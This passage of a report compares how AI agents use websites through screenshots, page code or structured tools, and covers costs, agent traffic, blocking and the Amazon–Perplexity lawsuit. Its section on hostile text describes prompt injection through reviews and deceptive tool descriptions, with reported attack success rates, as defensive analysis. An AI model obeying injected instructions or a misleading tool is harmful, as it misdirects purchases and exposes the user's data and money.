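But the agent in that experiment read only the page's code. In a different agent program that also supplied screenshots, GPT-5 completed 52.9% of the same tasks without tools, so improving the browser agent helped at least as much as adding the APIs. Lou and colleagues also added screenshots to the first agent on one of the sites, which raised GPT-5's score by 7.1 points without tools but only 2.2 points with them.

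Tools written by a model were less useful. One set, written by GPT-5 mini, raised the much weaker GPT-5 nano from 24.4% to 28.6%. It made no difference to GPT-5 mini itself, and GPT-5 did slightly worse, though the drop could be chance. In another set, many tools went unused because each combined a long sequence of actions in one call and suited only a particular task. The researchers recommend small, predictable tools that agents can combine, such as one that searches and another that adds an item to the basket, with the model deciding what to do between calls.

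### Agents that ignore their tools

Giving an agent access to tools can raise or lower its score. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from RankGround, tested two versions of the small model Qwen3-VL-8B on 309 desktop tasks, where they could use both the screen and a collection of 120 tools. With the tools available, the score of the version that reasons before acting rose from 30.5% to 34.5%, while the score of the version that doesn't fell from 25.4% to 19.5%.

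Even the reasoning version called a tool on only 55 of the 309 tasks, although 230 had a suitable one. It never called a tool in the media player VLC, where tools could have helped with 16 of 17 tasks, yet its score there rose from 24.7% to 40.0%. The non-reasoning version never called a tool in the picture editor GIMP, and its score there fell from 57.7% to 34.6%. Tool use can't explain these changes. Some are probably due to chance, and some may come from the extra text in the prompt.

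Fan and colleagues then trained the reasoning version with a reward for calling tools. The share of spreadsheet tasks where it used them rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on new tasks didn't improve.

An agent assigned one interface may use another, so a comparison's labels can be misleading. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares MCP with the command line on one software task, using five models in seven agent programs. The agent kept to its assigned MCP tools in only 6 of the 21 runs examined. With no MCP tools attached, the five widely used programs cost 5 to 28 times as much as the two simplest ones. Differences that large could easily hide the effect of the interface.

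### Tools that fill the prompt

The model also has to read tool definitions before it can choose a tool. According to *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026), a typical MCP server such as GitHub's has 80 tools, and each definition takes about 700 tokens. The definitions use about 55,000 tokens before the agent has done anything, the equivalent of 30 to 55 screenshots by Anthropic's estimate.

If the program had sent such a list on every turn, as Gemini in Chrome does, the eight calls in Reflex's test would have used another 440,000 tokens, eliminating most of the saving. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so the bill wouldn't grow quite as fast as the token count.

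One remedy is to start the agent with only two tools, one for finding others and one for calling them. These take up about 170 tokens, and the agent looks up other tools as it needs them. Each call then uses slightly more tokens, and the agent can fail to find a tool that it would have noticed in a full list.

Lou and colleagues measured the effect of long tool lists on web agents. The human-written APIs, which averaged 437 per site, produced the largest gains in success but also raised token use and the number of steps, because the agent had to search for the right API and study it. The only one of the three collections that reduced the number of steps had about eight tools per site.

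Calling tools can cost more than using a browser. On the GitLab tasks in the study by Bechard and colleagues, GPT-5.4 cost $0.40 per task with 81 MCP tools and $0.17 in the browser, and it completed far fewer tasks with the tools. The large number of tools may be part of the reason. Agents in the study also wasted effort on tools that couldn't return the answer.

### Which gains recur, and where the screen still wins

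The table below covers only comparisons that used the same models, or the same model families, on both sides. A positive number in the second column means that agents finished more tasks with the alternative interface:

| Comparison | Change in tasks finished (points) | Times faster | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops: page text to MCP | +5 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| *OpenComputer*: screen to command line | −6 | 4.4 | not given |
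| Zhou and colleagues: screen to original skills | −24 to −35 | 1.2 to 1.8 | not given |
| Bechard and colleagues: browser to terminal | −1 to +9 | 1.2 to 2.3 | 2.3 to 7.7 |
| nekuda: screenshots to WebMCP | +6 to +12 | 3.3 to 5.6 | 5 to 9.8 |

Tasks took less time in every row, and cost less wherever the researchers measured cost. The company with an interest in the result reported the largest savings, but the academic tests also found savings. The effect on success ranged from a loss of 35 points to a gain of 12, with the largest losses on the interface missing the most commands.

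These savings estimates may already be out of date, because none of the shopping, desktop or business-software tests used a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. A newer model would probably do better with both the screen and the tools, so it's unclear how much the gap would shrink.

Browser agents did better than terminal agents on a few kinds of business task. In ServiceNow, an administrator can temporarily act as another user. Browser agents managed this in 95% of attempts and terminal agents in none. When terminal agents tried, the API returned a success message, but the change never took effect because it depended on browser cookies. Browser agents were also better at one-click actions in GitLab, such as starring a project (81% against 71%), and at reading totals already calculated on the page. ServiceNow's drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows has no public API, so an agent has to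 use the screen.

Agents did better with the terminal when they had to get many details right at once. They correctly created 89% of ServiceNow records through the terminal and 67% through the browser.

An agent with both a browser and a terminal could in principle complete more tasks than an agent with only one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent completed 55 ServiceNow tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent completed 51 that the terminal agent failed. Always choosing the right interface would have raised the score from about 73% to 89%. When Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet both, it scored only 72.1%. It used the browser for 82% of its calls, despite instructions to prefer the terminal for work with data. Claude Opus 4.6 chose better and reached 83.0%, four points more than with the terminal alone, at a cost of $2.57 per task instead of $1.94.

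## What does it cost to adapt existing sites and software?

A restaurant owner might need an hour of a developer's time to turn a booking form into a tool, while a company with an old business system may have to build an API first. Either way, keeping the tools working as the site, the browser and the models change adds to the cost. The savings often go to someone other than the person who paid for the work.

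### The owner's work

Developers must first choose what agents may do. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 official MCP servers with the APIs behind them. The median server offered tools for only 19% of its API's operations. The median was 68% for APIs with up to 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300. Developers favoured searches and lists, and mostly left out deletions, account settings and permissions. That caution is sensible, but every omission is something an agent can't do, like ordering the iPad in the previous section.

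Each tool then needs a description that a model can understand. Mastouri and colleagues cite a study of 856 tools in which 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one flaw and 56% didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. Error messages also need to be specific. Chrome for Developers' *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to filter flights before it has searched for any. The tool should return an instruction to search first, because a generic error wouldn't explain what to do next.

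*Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP* (Jones, 2026) advises developers to apply the same checks to an agent's tool call as to a user's click. A tool that updates a shopping basket must still confirm that the product exists and that this user may change this basket. For serious actions, Chrome for Developers recommends that the user's approval cover one exact plan, expire soon and lapse if anything changes. For example, approval to book a table at 7:30 wouldn't cover a booking at 9:15.

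Testing takes longer than for an ordinary function, because models differ and the same model can behave differently on the same request. If a site has five tools and a developer tests each with ten requests, running every request three times on each of three models, that makes 450 runs, and the developer has to read the failures. Chrome for Developers also suggests recording the versions of the browser, agent, model and WebMCP draft, so the developer can trace a later failure to whatever changed.

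Finally, the tools have to match the visible page. If the bistro raises its limit from six guests to eight on the form but not in a separately written tool, agents will keep turning away groups of eight.

### Three starting points

The easiest site to adapt is a modern web application that can reuse its own functions, as the bistro's `book_table` tool did earlier. The owner pays for a few hours of a developer's time, and people who send agents to the site get their tasks done faster and for less money.

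An old business system without an API is much harder to adapt. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor in Brazil who had to log in to a laboratory's web portal and download each patient's breast-scan report by hand. The portal had no button for downloading a PDF, and it labelled the scans inconsistently. Only the laboratory could add an API, so the doctor had to keep clicking or have a program click for her. Here the customer pays for the adaptation and benefits from it, while the owner of the old system does nothing.

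An owner with access to the old code can build an API, but first has to find out which rules the screens enforce. Suppose an order form blocks purchases above a customer's credit limit, but the database behind it accepts orders of any size. An API that writes straight to the database would let agents exceed the limit.

A small site with no developer depends on its suppliers. Cloudflare offers a switch that adds WebMCP tools to a site without changing its code. In the preview that Rowe describes, the switch provides two sets of tools. One reads information about the origin of the site's images. The other is the script described earlier, which works only if the site already runs an MCP server. Without that server, agents can check where the bistro's images came from but can't book a table through a tool. The company that supplies the bistro's booking form could help more by writing one tool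 for all its restaurants and spreading the cost across their fees.

### How many tasks pay for the work?

The work pays for itself when the savings on individual tasks add up to its cost:

*N* = (*B* + *U*) / (*p* − *q*)

*N* is the number of tasks needed, *B* is the cost of building the tools, and *U* is the cost of upkeep over the period. One task costs *p* through the page and *q* with the tools.

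*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of web agents, gives a recent figure for *p*. Running 300 tasks with GPT 6.1 Sol cost $166 in model fees, including retries, or about $0.55 per task. The other figures here are assumptions:

- A developer costs $75 an hour.
- Building the tools takes 40 hours, or $3,000.
- Upkeep takes two hours a month for two years, or $3,600.
- The tools cut the cost of a task by 80%, to $0.11. This makes tasks five times cheaper, well within the range of the earlier comparisons.

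The owner then needs 6,600/0.44, or 15,000 tasks, which is about 20 a day for two years. A busy shop might reach that, but the bistro wouldn't. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| None | 15,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 does the tasks, at $1.29 each through the page | 6,400 |
| Upkeep takes eight hours a month | 39,500 |
| One hour's work on a form, with no upkeep | 170 |

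The price for Opus 5.5 comes from the same tests. In the business-software study by Bechard and colleagues, using a single API tool instead of a browser saved $3.14 per task with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At that rate, the owner would need only 2,100 tasks to break even. Cheaper models make the tools harder to justify. If the price of every task halves, with or without tools, the saving per task also halves, and the owner needs twice as many tasks.

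The formula also combines costs and savings that may fall to different people. A company that runs agents on its own software pays for the tools and keeps the savings. On a public site, the owner pays the developer, but the customer or the company running the agent saves the $0.44.

The owner of a public site gains if more customers finish what they came to do. If the tools raise the completion rate by five percentage points, as MCP did in the test with four online shops, and each completed order brings $10 in profit, the owner earns an extra $0.50 per attempt on average and recovers the $6,600 after 13,200 attempts. But completion rates fell in several of the other tests because tools were missing, and an owner in that position would lose orders as well as the money spent on the tools.

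### Leaving the interface alone

An owner who changes nothing spends nothing on development, but agents have to do extra work on every run. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) compares agents' visits to business sites that were ready for agents with visits to sites that weren't. Agents needed 6.8 turns and 55 seconds on the unprepared sites, compared with 5.5 turns and 48 seconds on the prepared ones. On the unprepared sites, 56% of runs ended with an answer based on the business's own site, compared with 78% on the prepared ones.

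With failed runs included, each such answer cost 64% more on average, with increases from 11% to 93% across four agent programs. Whoever ran the agent paid the difference. Better pages might not remove all of the extra cost, because the unprepared sites also blocked agents about twice as often.

A redesign can cause further failures. The six designs that Ishmam and Marino used in *TimeWarp* range from the style of the early web to modern pages with pop-up advertisements. The content of the three sites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop) and the 231 goals stayed the same. People completed 97.1% of the tasks. The table shows how often the small model Qwen-3 4B succeeded when it read the accessibility tree, depending on which designs the researchers had trained it on:

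| Training | Design 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Without training on any of the site designs, the model's success rate varied by less than five points across them. After training on the oldest design alone, it did less than half as well on the modern one. Training on five designs gave much better results, even on the sixth, which the model hadn't seen. So an agent developer can reduce the damage from redesigns by paying for more varied training.

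These figures probably overstate the risk for an agent built on a leading model. The models tested were small, and few owners redesign a site so drastically. A separate "teacher" agent, which produced the training examples, completed 757 of 768 tasks across all six designs. It had the expected answer and a plan that people had checked on only one design, so its score isn't a fair measure of its ability. The result does suggest that a written plan can remain useful when the page changes.

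### What scripted clicks cost to maintain

Companies were automating old systems long before language models could use a computer. In robotic process automation (RPA), scripts, usually called bots, replay recorded or programmed clicks and keystrokes. Bots don't need a model to interpret the screen, so they are fast and cheap to run as long as the interface doesn't change.

Schulz and colleagues wrote a script for the laboratory portal and compared it with an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older, inexpensive model. Each processed 69 patients twice, a week apart:

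| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Running cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Correct reports collected | 142 of 142 | 137 of 142 |
| Wrong or duplicate downloads | 5 | 11 |

The test favoured the script because the portal's design didn't change and the running costs exclude the time spent writing and repairing the programs. According to *UFO2* (2025), even moving a button or renaming a menu can break an RPA script without warning.

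Surveys suggest that bots break often. Forrester found in 2019 that 45% of firms had bots break at least once a week, according to Naviant's *Centralized Automation, Resiliency, and Low-Maintenance Bots Pave the Way to RPA Success*. In a 2022 survey covered by IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users*, 41% of respondents said a repair took more than five hours. Tricentis paid for the first survey and Robocorp for the second. Both sold automation software and had a reason to highlight other products' failings, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

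Even rare repairs matter when there isn't much work to automate. At $75 an hour, a five-hour repair costs $375. The laboratory script saved about $0.16 per report compared with the agent, so one repair would cancel the savings on roughly 2,400 reports. For a single clinic that needs a few hundred reports a year, the agent could be cheaper overall if it keeps working after a redesign that would break the script, which Schulz and colleagues couldn't test. A hospital group that downloads thousands of reports a week should probably use the script.

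US government audits are better evidence of how much work bots save, because the auditors had nothing to sell. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported that 14 bots were saving 13,644 hours of work a year. Its inspector general found seven bots saving 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023). The General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the government, claimed that more than 70 bots freed over 240,000 hours a year. Its inspector general, GSA OIG, found in 2023 that the agency lacked evidence for these savings.

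Agencies also had trouble keeping track of the bots' costs and permissions. In TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), auditors told the US tax service to record direct and indirect costs so it would know each bot's true cost. Petersen (2024) reports that the General Services Administration hadn't consistently updated its security plans to cover the bots' access and had no process for removing retired bots.

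Structured tools avoid RPA's most common failure, because moving a button doesn't change the function behind it. But an owner who forgets to withdraw an old tool has much the same security problem as an agency that forgets to shut down an old bot.

### Generating tools from existing code

An owner with an API can use a program to write the tools. Many APIs come with an OpenAPI specification, a file that lists each operation and its inputs in a standard form. Mastouri and colleagues built AutoMCP, which turns such a file into an MCP server, and tested it on 77 APIs. At first, 76% of the sampled tools (1,666 of 2,190) ran without an error.

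Most failures affected a whole API at once, because its specification left out a sign-in method or gave an unusable web address. All 151 sampled Stripe tools failed at first but worked after an automated repair of the specification. Repairs raised the overall success rate to 94.2%.

If AutoMCP made one tool per operation, it could produce hundreds for a large API, and models choose less reliably from long lists even when every tool works. It therefore merges some operations and removes groups that official servers usually omit, such as deletions and user management. These changes cut the median number of tools by a third. An owner whose customers need a removed function still has to notice that it's missing and restore it.

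Generated tools can become outdated when the software changes. *HarnessAPI* (2026) points out that a tool layer built on top of an existing API can stop matching it, and instead generates the API and the MCP tools from the same code. The Reflex plugin mentioned earlier applies this idea to the visible page. According to Reflex's *500,000 Tokens to Click a Dropdown*, each endpoint comes from the function behind a control, so a change to that function affects both people and agents.

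But the owner must have built the application with Reflex, and the company still wrote about 30 lines of code to make the endpoints convenient for its test agent. Generated tools mostly help owners of well-documented or recently built software, who already had the least work to do, and they don't help with the laboratory portal.

### Skills learned from past runs

Agent developers can reduce repeated work without any help from site owners. *WEBXSKILL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to search 2,500 recorded agent runs for useful sequences of actions, such as looking up a product in a shop. Each sequence became a skill with blanks for details such as the product's name, plus a written explanation of every step. The agent can run the whole skill with one call, or follow the explanation and choose its own clicks.

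On 154 WebArena tasks, giving GPT-5 skills it could run with a single call raised its success rate from 59.7% to 69.5%. On WebVoyager, which uses live sites, the rate rose from 71.9% to 86.1%. The main benefit was more completed tasks, since the average number of steps on WebArena fell only from 10.4 to 9.3.

The skills also need testing. When the researchers left out the step that tests each skill and discards those that fail, the success rate fell to 55.2%, lower than with no skills at all. Individual skills ran successfully 96% of the time in the shop but 52% of the time in its administration system, although many of the failures there were harmless.

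A skill that replays stored clicks depends on the page's structure, much as an RPA script does. The written explanations are more flexible. With explanations learned only from the WebArena sites, GPT-5 completed 85.1% of the WebVoyager tasks, almost as many as with skills made for the WebVoyager sites. Similarly, the teacher agent succeeded with written plans across six designs.

Agents can also save notes about APIs. Bechard and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 take notes as it worked through their business tasks from the terminal. Its average cost per task fell by 43.7% on ServiceNow, from $0.78 to $0.44, and by 23.9% on ERPNext. On GitLab, where the model already had good knowledge of the API, the cost rose slightly, from $0.28 to $0.31. Most of the notes were about pitfalls, such as fields whose on-screen names differ from their API names.

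The agent's developer or user pays for these skills and benefits from them. The site owner pays nothing and may gain some completed orders. But if agent companies keep their skills private, each must learn the same bistro form separately, and a redesign can force all of them to learn it again.

### Adapters written by coding agents

A coding agent can write an adapter, the code that connects a tool to an existing function. According to Daniel Vaughan's *WebMCP Site Tools* (2026), OpenAI's Codex can write the first version of a site's WebMCP tools.

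The closest evidence on cost comes from migrating features out of an old system, which is a larger job than adapting it. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an agent migrated features at an average cost of $4.19 and in just under five minutes each. The most complex features averaged $10.23. The agent used nearly all of its tokens to read the old code, which it reread at each stage of its reasoning. Writing an adapter may be cheaper, but the agent still has to find the rules hidden in the old screens, and a person has to check that it found them.

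Suppose the tools in the break-even example need ten adapters at $4.19 each, and a developer spends eight hours reviewing them instead of 40 hours writing them. The building cost falls from $3,000 to about $640, and the number of tasks needed to break even falls from 15,000 to about 9,600. Upkeep now makes up 85% of the total cost, so the owner would save more if the coding agent could also update and test the tools after every change to the site.

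Cheaper coding makes the biggest difference to owners who have the source code but could never justify a full project. The laboratory could add an API to its portal for less money, and its customers could then stop paying for scripts and agents. The doctor can't commission the API herself, but she can have a coding agent write and repair her download script. That removes much of the cost of RPA for her, though every other clinic that uses the portal needs its own script.

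## Do websites want agents to use them?

Some owners want agents to use their sites, but others have good reasons to refuse, even if the technical work of supporting agents is cheap. A restaurant loses nothing when an agent books a table without looking at the photographs. A newspaper that depends on advertising may earn nothing when an agent reads an article, and a large marketplace may earn less from an agent's order than from a person's.

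### Who gains and who loses

A shop that profits from the goods it sells has a reason to admit agents, because an order is worth the same whether a person or an agent places it. The nearest evidence on sales is about people who followed links from AI assistants and then did their own shopping. Adobe's *AI-driven traffic surges across industries* reports that these visitors were 31% more likely to buy than others in the 2025 holiday season. The figure shows only that AI assistants can send shops good customers.

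A shop that sells advertising can earn less from agents than from people, even if agents buy more often. Suppose three in every 100 human visitors place an order, and each order brings $10 in profit. If agents bought 31% more often, 100 visits would bring 3.93 orders and an extra $9.30 in profit. But if the agents ignored sponsored listings, a shop that earns more than about nine cents per human visit from those listings would still make less money overall.

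A small shop that turns an agent away probably loses the order to a competitor, while a dominant marketplace can expect many customers to come back and shop themselves. The marketplace also has more to lose from admitting agents, because an agent chooses which products the customer hears about. PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing* adds that an agent may not respond to follow-up advertising, and its visit may not match a loyalty account.

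Publishers that earn money from page views have the weakest reason to cooperate. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that human traffic has fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. Publishers and AI companies have signed more than 50 agreements since 2023. The three work for Cloudflare, which sells publishers tools for blocking and charging AI companies, but they still concede that licensing probably won't fully replace the lost income.

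Charging for each visit could recover some of the money. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni, also from Cloudflare) suggests that a recipe site could charge a fraction of a cent per fetch. If the site now earns $10 per thousand page views, or one cent per view, it would need four fetches at a quarter of a cent each to replace the income from one view.

A tax office or passport service has no advertising revenue to lose, and an agent that fills in a form correctly could save a phone call. But the office has to know who is applying, and a few people with agents could take all the available appointments. There is little evidence on how public services treat agents. PPC Land reports that government was one of seven sectors that together received about 2% of agent traffic in May 2026.

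### How much traffic comes from agents?

Very few website visitors were agents in a count from November. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, covered 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and found that 0.2% were agents browsing for a person and 44% were ordinary bots. Excluding those bots, about one visitor in 300 was an agent. Packer sells a service that detects bots and agents, so he had no reason to understate the number.

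Much larger figures usually count every kind of automated program. Cloudflare found that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, and the French security company Thales put bots at 53% of traffic (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*). Those totals include search engines and scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk). Weiss and colleagues misleadingly call the non-human majority "agent traffic", though they also report that 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare classified in June were for training AI models.

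Agent traffic is growing quickly from a small base. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, measured an increase of 7,851% during 2025, or roughly eightyfold. Its *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) records another 27% in August. DataDome, a competitor, reported that AI agent traffic on its network rose 41.5% in the third quarter, to nearly 25 billion requests (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*). DataDome's category may be broader than Packer's, because *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same report as covering AI bots.

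The mix of agents can change within months. In August, HUMAN Security attributed 40.7% of agent traffic to Perplexity's Comet browser, 22% to Claude's Chrome extension and 19.8% to ChatGPT Agent. By November, Meta's Muse was sending most of the agent requests that HUMAN observed, according to *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026).

Most agents seem to be looking rather than buying. In August, 80% of their activity was on product and search pages, 7.1% on account pages, 5.5% on sign-in pages and 2.1% at checkout.

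Most shops would still earn little from agents. With Packer's share, about 200 of a shop's 100,000 monthly visitors would be agents. If 4% of them placed an order, at a profit of $10 each, the shop would make $80, while two hours of upkeep for the tools would cost $150 at the rate in the previous section. An owner may therefore do nothing about agents without objecting to them.

### Blocking, testing and charging

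Some owners are deliberately making access harder. These are the shares of agent traffic that HUMAN Security's customers blocked, from PPC Land and from HUMAN Security's own monthly reports:

| Month in 2026 | Agent traffic blocked |
|---|---|
| April | 8.2% |
| May | nearly 9% |
| June | 21.3% |
| July | 17.5% |
| August | 21.9% |

These customers had bought protection against bots, so the rates are probably much higher than on the web as a whole. DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. Only 2.4% had full protection (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome sells bot protection, but its test suggests that most site owners haven't set up a serious barrier.

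The oldest method is robots.txt, which dates from 1994 (Calvano, 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*). The file is only a request, so programs can ignore it. In the first half of 2026, the monitoring company TollBit found that roughly 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified in Europe had reached pages that robots.txt disallowed, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*.

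Part of the reason is disagreement about what counts as a bot. OpenAI treats a fetch requested by a ChatGPT user as more like a person clicking a link than a crawler sweeping a site. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey robots.txt, even when a user makes the request (Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*).

Site owners can use bot detection software to enforce their policy on agents. The software estimates whether a visitor is automated from how it identifies itself and behaves, and the site can then slow, restrict or block the visitor. A site can also show a human-verification test, such as a box to tick or pictures to sort. An agent that respects the test has to stop and ask its user to complete it, so the user can't leave the agent to book a table unattended.

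Detection systems can also mistake people for agents. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study that found "soft block" rates of 7% to 15% from such errors on real traffic. A shop that uses strict settings to keep agents out can lose human customers.

Website owners can charge bots for access instead of admitting them for free or blocking them. In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced a pay-per-crawl system and began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains. Both measures mainly concern companies that collect pages in bulk. A diner's agent might fetch only the menu and the booking form, and few restaurants would want to charge for that.

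### Telling a customer's agent from a scraper

An agent that looks through a shop quickly and checks out may be helping a customer or committing fraud. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) points out that the behaviour can be the same in both cases and only the intent differs. Signing in poses a similar problem, since an agent that enters its user's password can look like a thief trying a stolen one.

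A site has several clues, none of them sufficient alone:

- A cryptographic signature, which ChatGPT Agent adds to its requests, can confirm which company's agent is visiting.
- A signed-in account connects the visit to a known customer, although a thief can also use an account.
- The number of pages helps, because one shopper's errand needs far fewer than copying a whole catalogue.
- The action itself determines how much certainty the site needs.

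The bistro could let any program read the menu at a reasonable pace, require a signature before accepting a booking, and ask the diner to approve a deposit in person. HUMAN Security recommends this kind of graduated policy and warns that an owner who blocks all unknown automation may also block customers.

Many sites haven't made these distinctions. Between August and early October 2025, Akamai's customers restricted ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at a user's request, more than any other bot, ahead of crawlers from ByteDance, Anthropic and Meta (Akamai's *AI Pulse*). This ranking may partly reflect how many requests each bot made, but Akamai's customers were clearly not exempting the agents closest to a human visitor.

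### Amazon and the Comet browser

The best-known dispute over a user's agent is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to interact with the store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to add an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

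Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity said Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws and ordered it to keep its agents off Amazon's systems while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the appeals court suspended that order during the appeal.

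On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order. Its reasoning depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the technical steps that the judges relied on:

1. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
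3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The assistant follows them in the shopper's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that the assistant is a tool rather than a person under the hacking law. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win on that claim, and the California claim failed for the same reason.

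The reasoning may not extend to every agent. Some agents use a remote browser on a company's servers, and those servers do contact the site. A court could reasonably decide that the company is accessing the site, even if a customer gave the instructions.

The judges also did not order Amazon to make its site work with Comet. In a legal alert for retailers, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) point out that Amazon can still set terms of service, and that claims based on contract or other legal wrongs remain possible.

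Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). In early December 2026, it seems that Perplexity could still offer its assistant on Amazon and that the case was back in the district court without a final decision.

### Companies that have opened to agents

Other companies, including DoorDash, Visa, Stripe and Coinbase, have launched command-line tools for agents, according to Osmonbekov, who cites a report by Rudy Yang of the research firm PitchBook. Stripe says agents already send 70% of the commands it receives through its command-line tool or similar access to its API. Payment companies have a reason to help agents because they can earn a fee on a transaction whether a person or an agent starts it.

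These companies aren't necessarily more willing than Amazon to let agents use their websites freely. With a command-line tool or an API, the company decides which actions to offer, can require a key, and can cut off a customer who misuses it. Comet used Amazon's ordinary pages uninvited and could click whatever its user could click. A marketplace could, without contradiction, offer tools to chosen partners and block every other agent.

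Even companies that welcome agents worry about unauthorised access. According to figures Osmonbekov reports, about a quarter of developers now design APIs mainly for agents, and over half of those developers cite unauthorised agent access as a security concern.

### Hostile text and false tool descriptions

A customer's own agent can also cause harm if someone else redirects it. A language model receives the user's request and the page's content in the same stream of tokens. If a review on the bistro's page contains an instruction addressed to AI assistants, the model may follow it as if the diner had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The instruction can reach the model through the page's code or through text in a screenshot, and the attack is most dangerous when the agent has access to the user's email, files or payment details.

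The person who wrote the instruction may have no connection with the site, so an honest shop can still publish a review, product listing or advertisement that misdirects an agent. The shop's owner may then have to deal with a wrong order and an angry customer.

Structured tools remove some of this text, but the agent must still trust the site to describe its tools accurately, because WebMCP doesn't ensure that a tool's description matches what it does. A dishonest site could describe a tool as showing the total price when it actually places the order. The site's developer also supplies the label that marks a tool as read-only, so the label doesn't protect against deliberate deception.

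The description can also mislead in less dramatic ways. A shop that has lost its advertising income could offer a tool for finding "the best match" that lists sponsored products first, and the customer's agent would have no easy way to tell.

WebMCP's proposed labels for untrusted content and consequential actions, described earlier, help a browser handle reviews and purchases on an honest site. User confirmation is better protection because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, and the form version of WebMCP requires it by default. With a scripted tool, the browser can show the user the values the agent is about to send, but not what the function will do with them.

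Asking the user to confirm an action doesn't help if the harm comes earlier. An agent that follows a hostile review and recommends a worse restaurant may never do anything that needs approval. Frequent requests for approval also defeat the purpose of sending an agent, and people may stop reading them. The sensible compromise is for the agent to ask only before it transfers money, shares personal data or makes a commitment, and to show the exact details when it asks.

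In tests, technical defences have reduced the risk without removing it. When Anthropic introduced its Chrome extension in August 2025, it reported that hostile instructions succeeded in 23.6% of its tests without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, in a different test with an attacker that adapted its attempts. Newer models may do better, but even at a 1% rate, some attacks would succeed if there were many of them.

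### May users send an agent in their place?

The best argument for letting users send agents to a website is that the users already have permission to use it. A shopper may use a password manager, a screen reader or a browser that fills in addresses, and the shop doesn't get to choose these tools. Perplexity compared its assistant to Safari completing a checkout form. If shops could choose their customers' tools, they could ban the ones that help people compare prices or avoid sponsored products.

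This argument has support outside the company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla filed a brief supporting Perplexity, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute. The appeals court also thought that keeping the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon's best argument is about responsibility. In its request for a rehearing, it said website owners are entitled, and best placed, to guard against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of powerful agents (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). A password manager fills in one form when its user asks, whereas an agent chooses its own steps, which hostile text on a page can change. If the agent buys the wrong goods, the shop has to process the return, even though the shop had no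 say in which agent the customer used.

Whether a website wants agents also depends on how many each person uses. A restaurant that takes bookings from anyone hasn't necessarily agreed to let one person use 50 agents to hold every table on a Friday evening. Limits on bookings per customer would deal with that without banning agents, and they would apply equally to someone making many bookings by hand.

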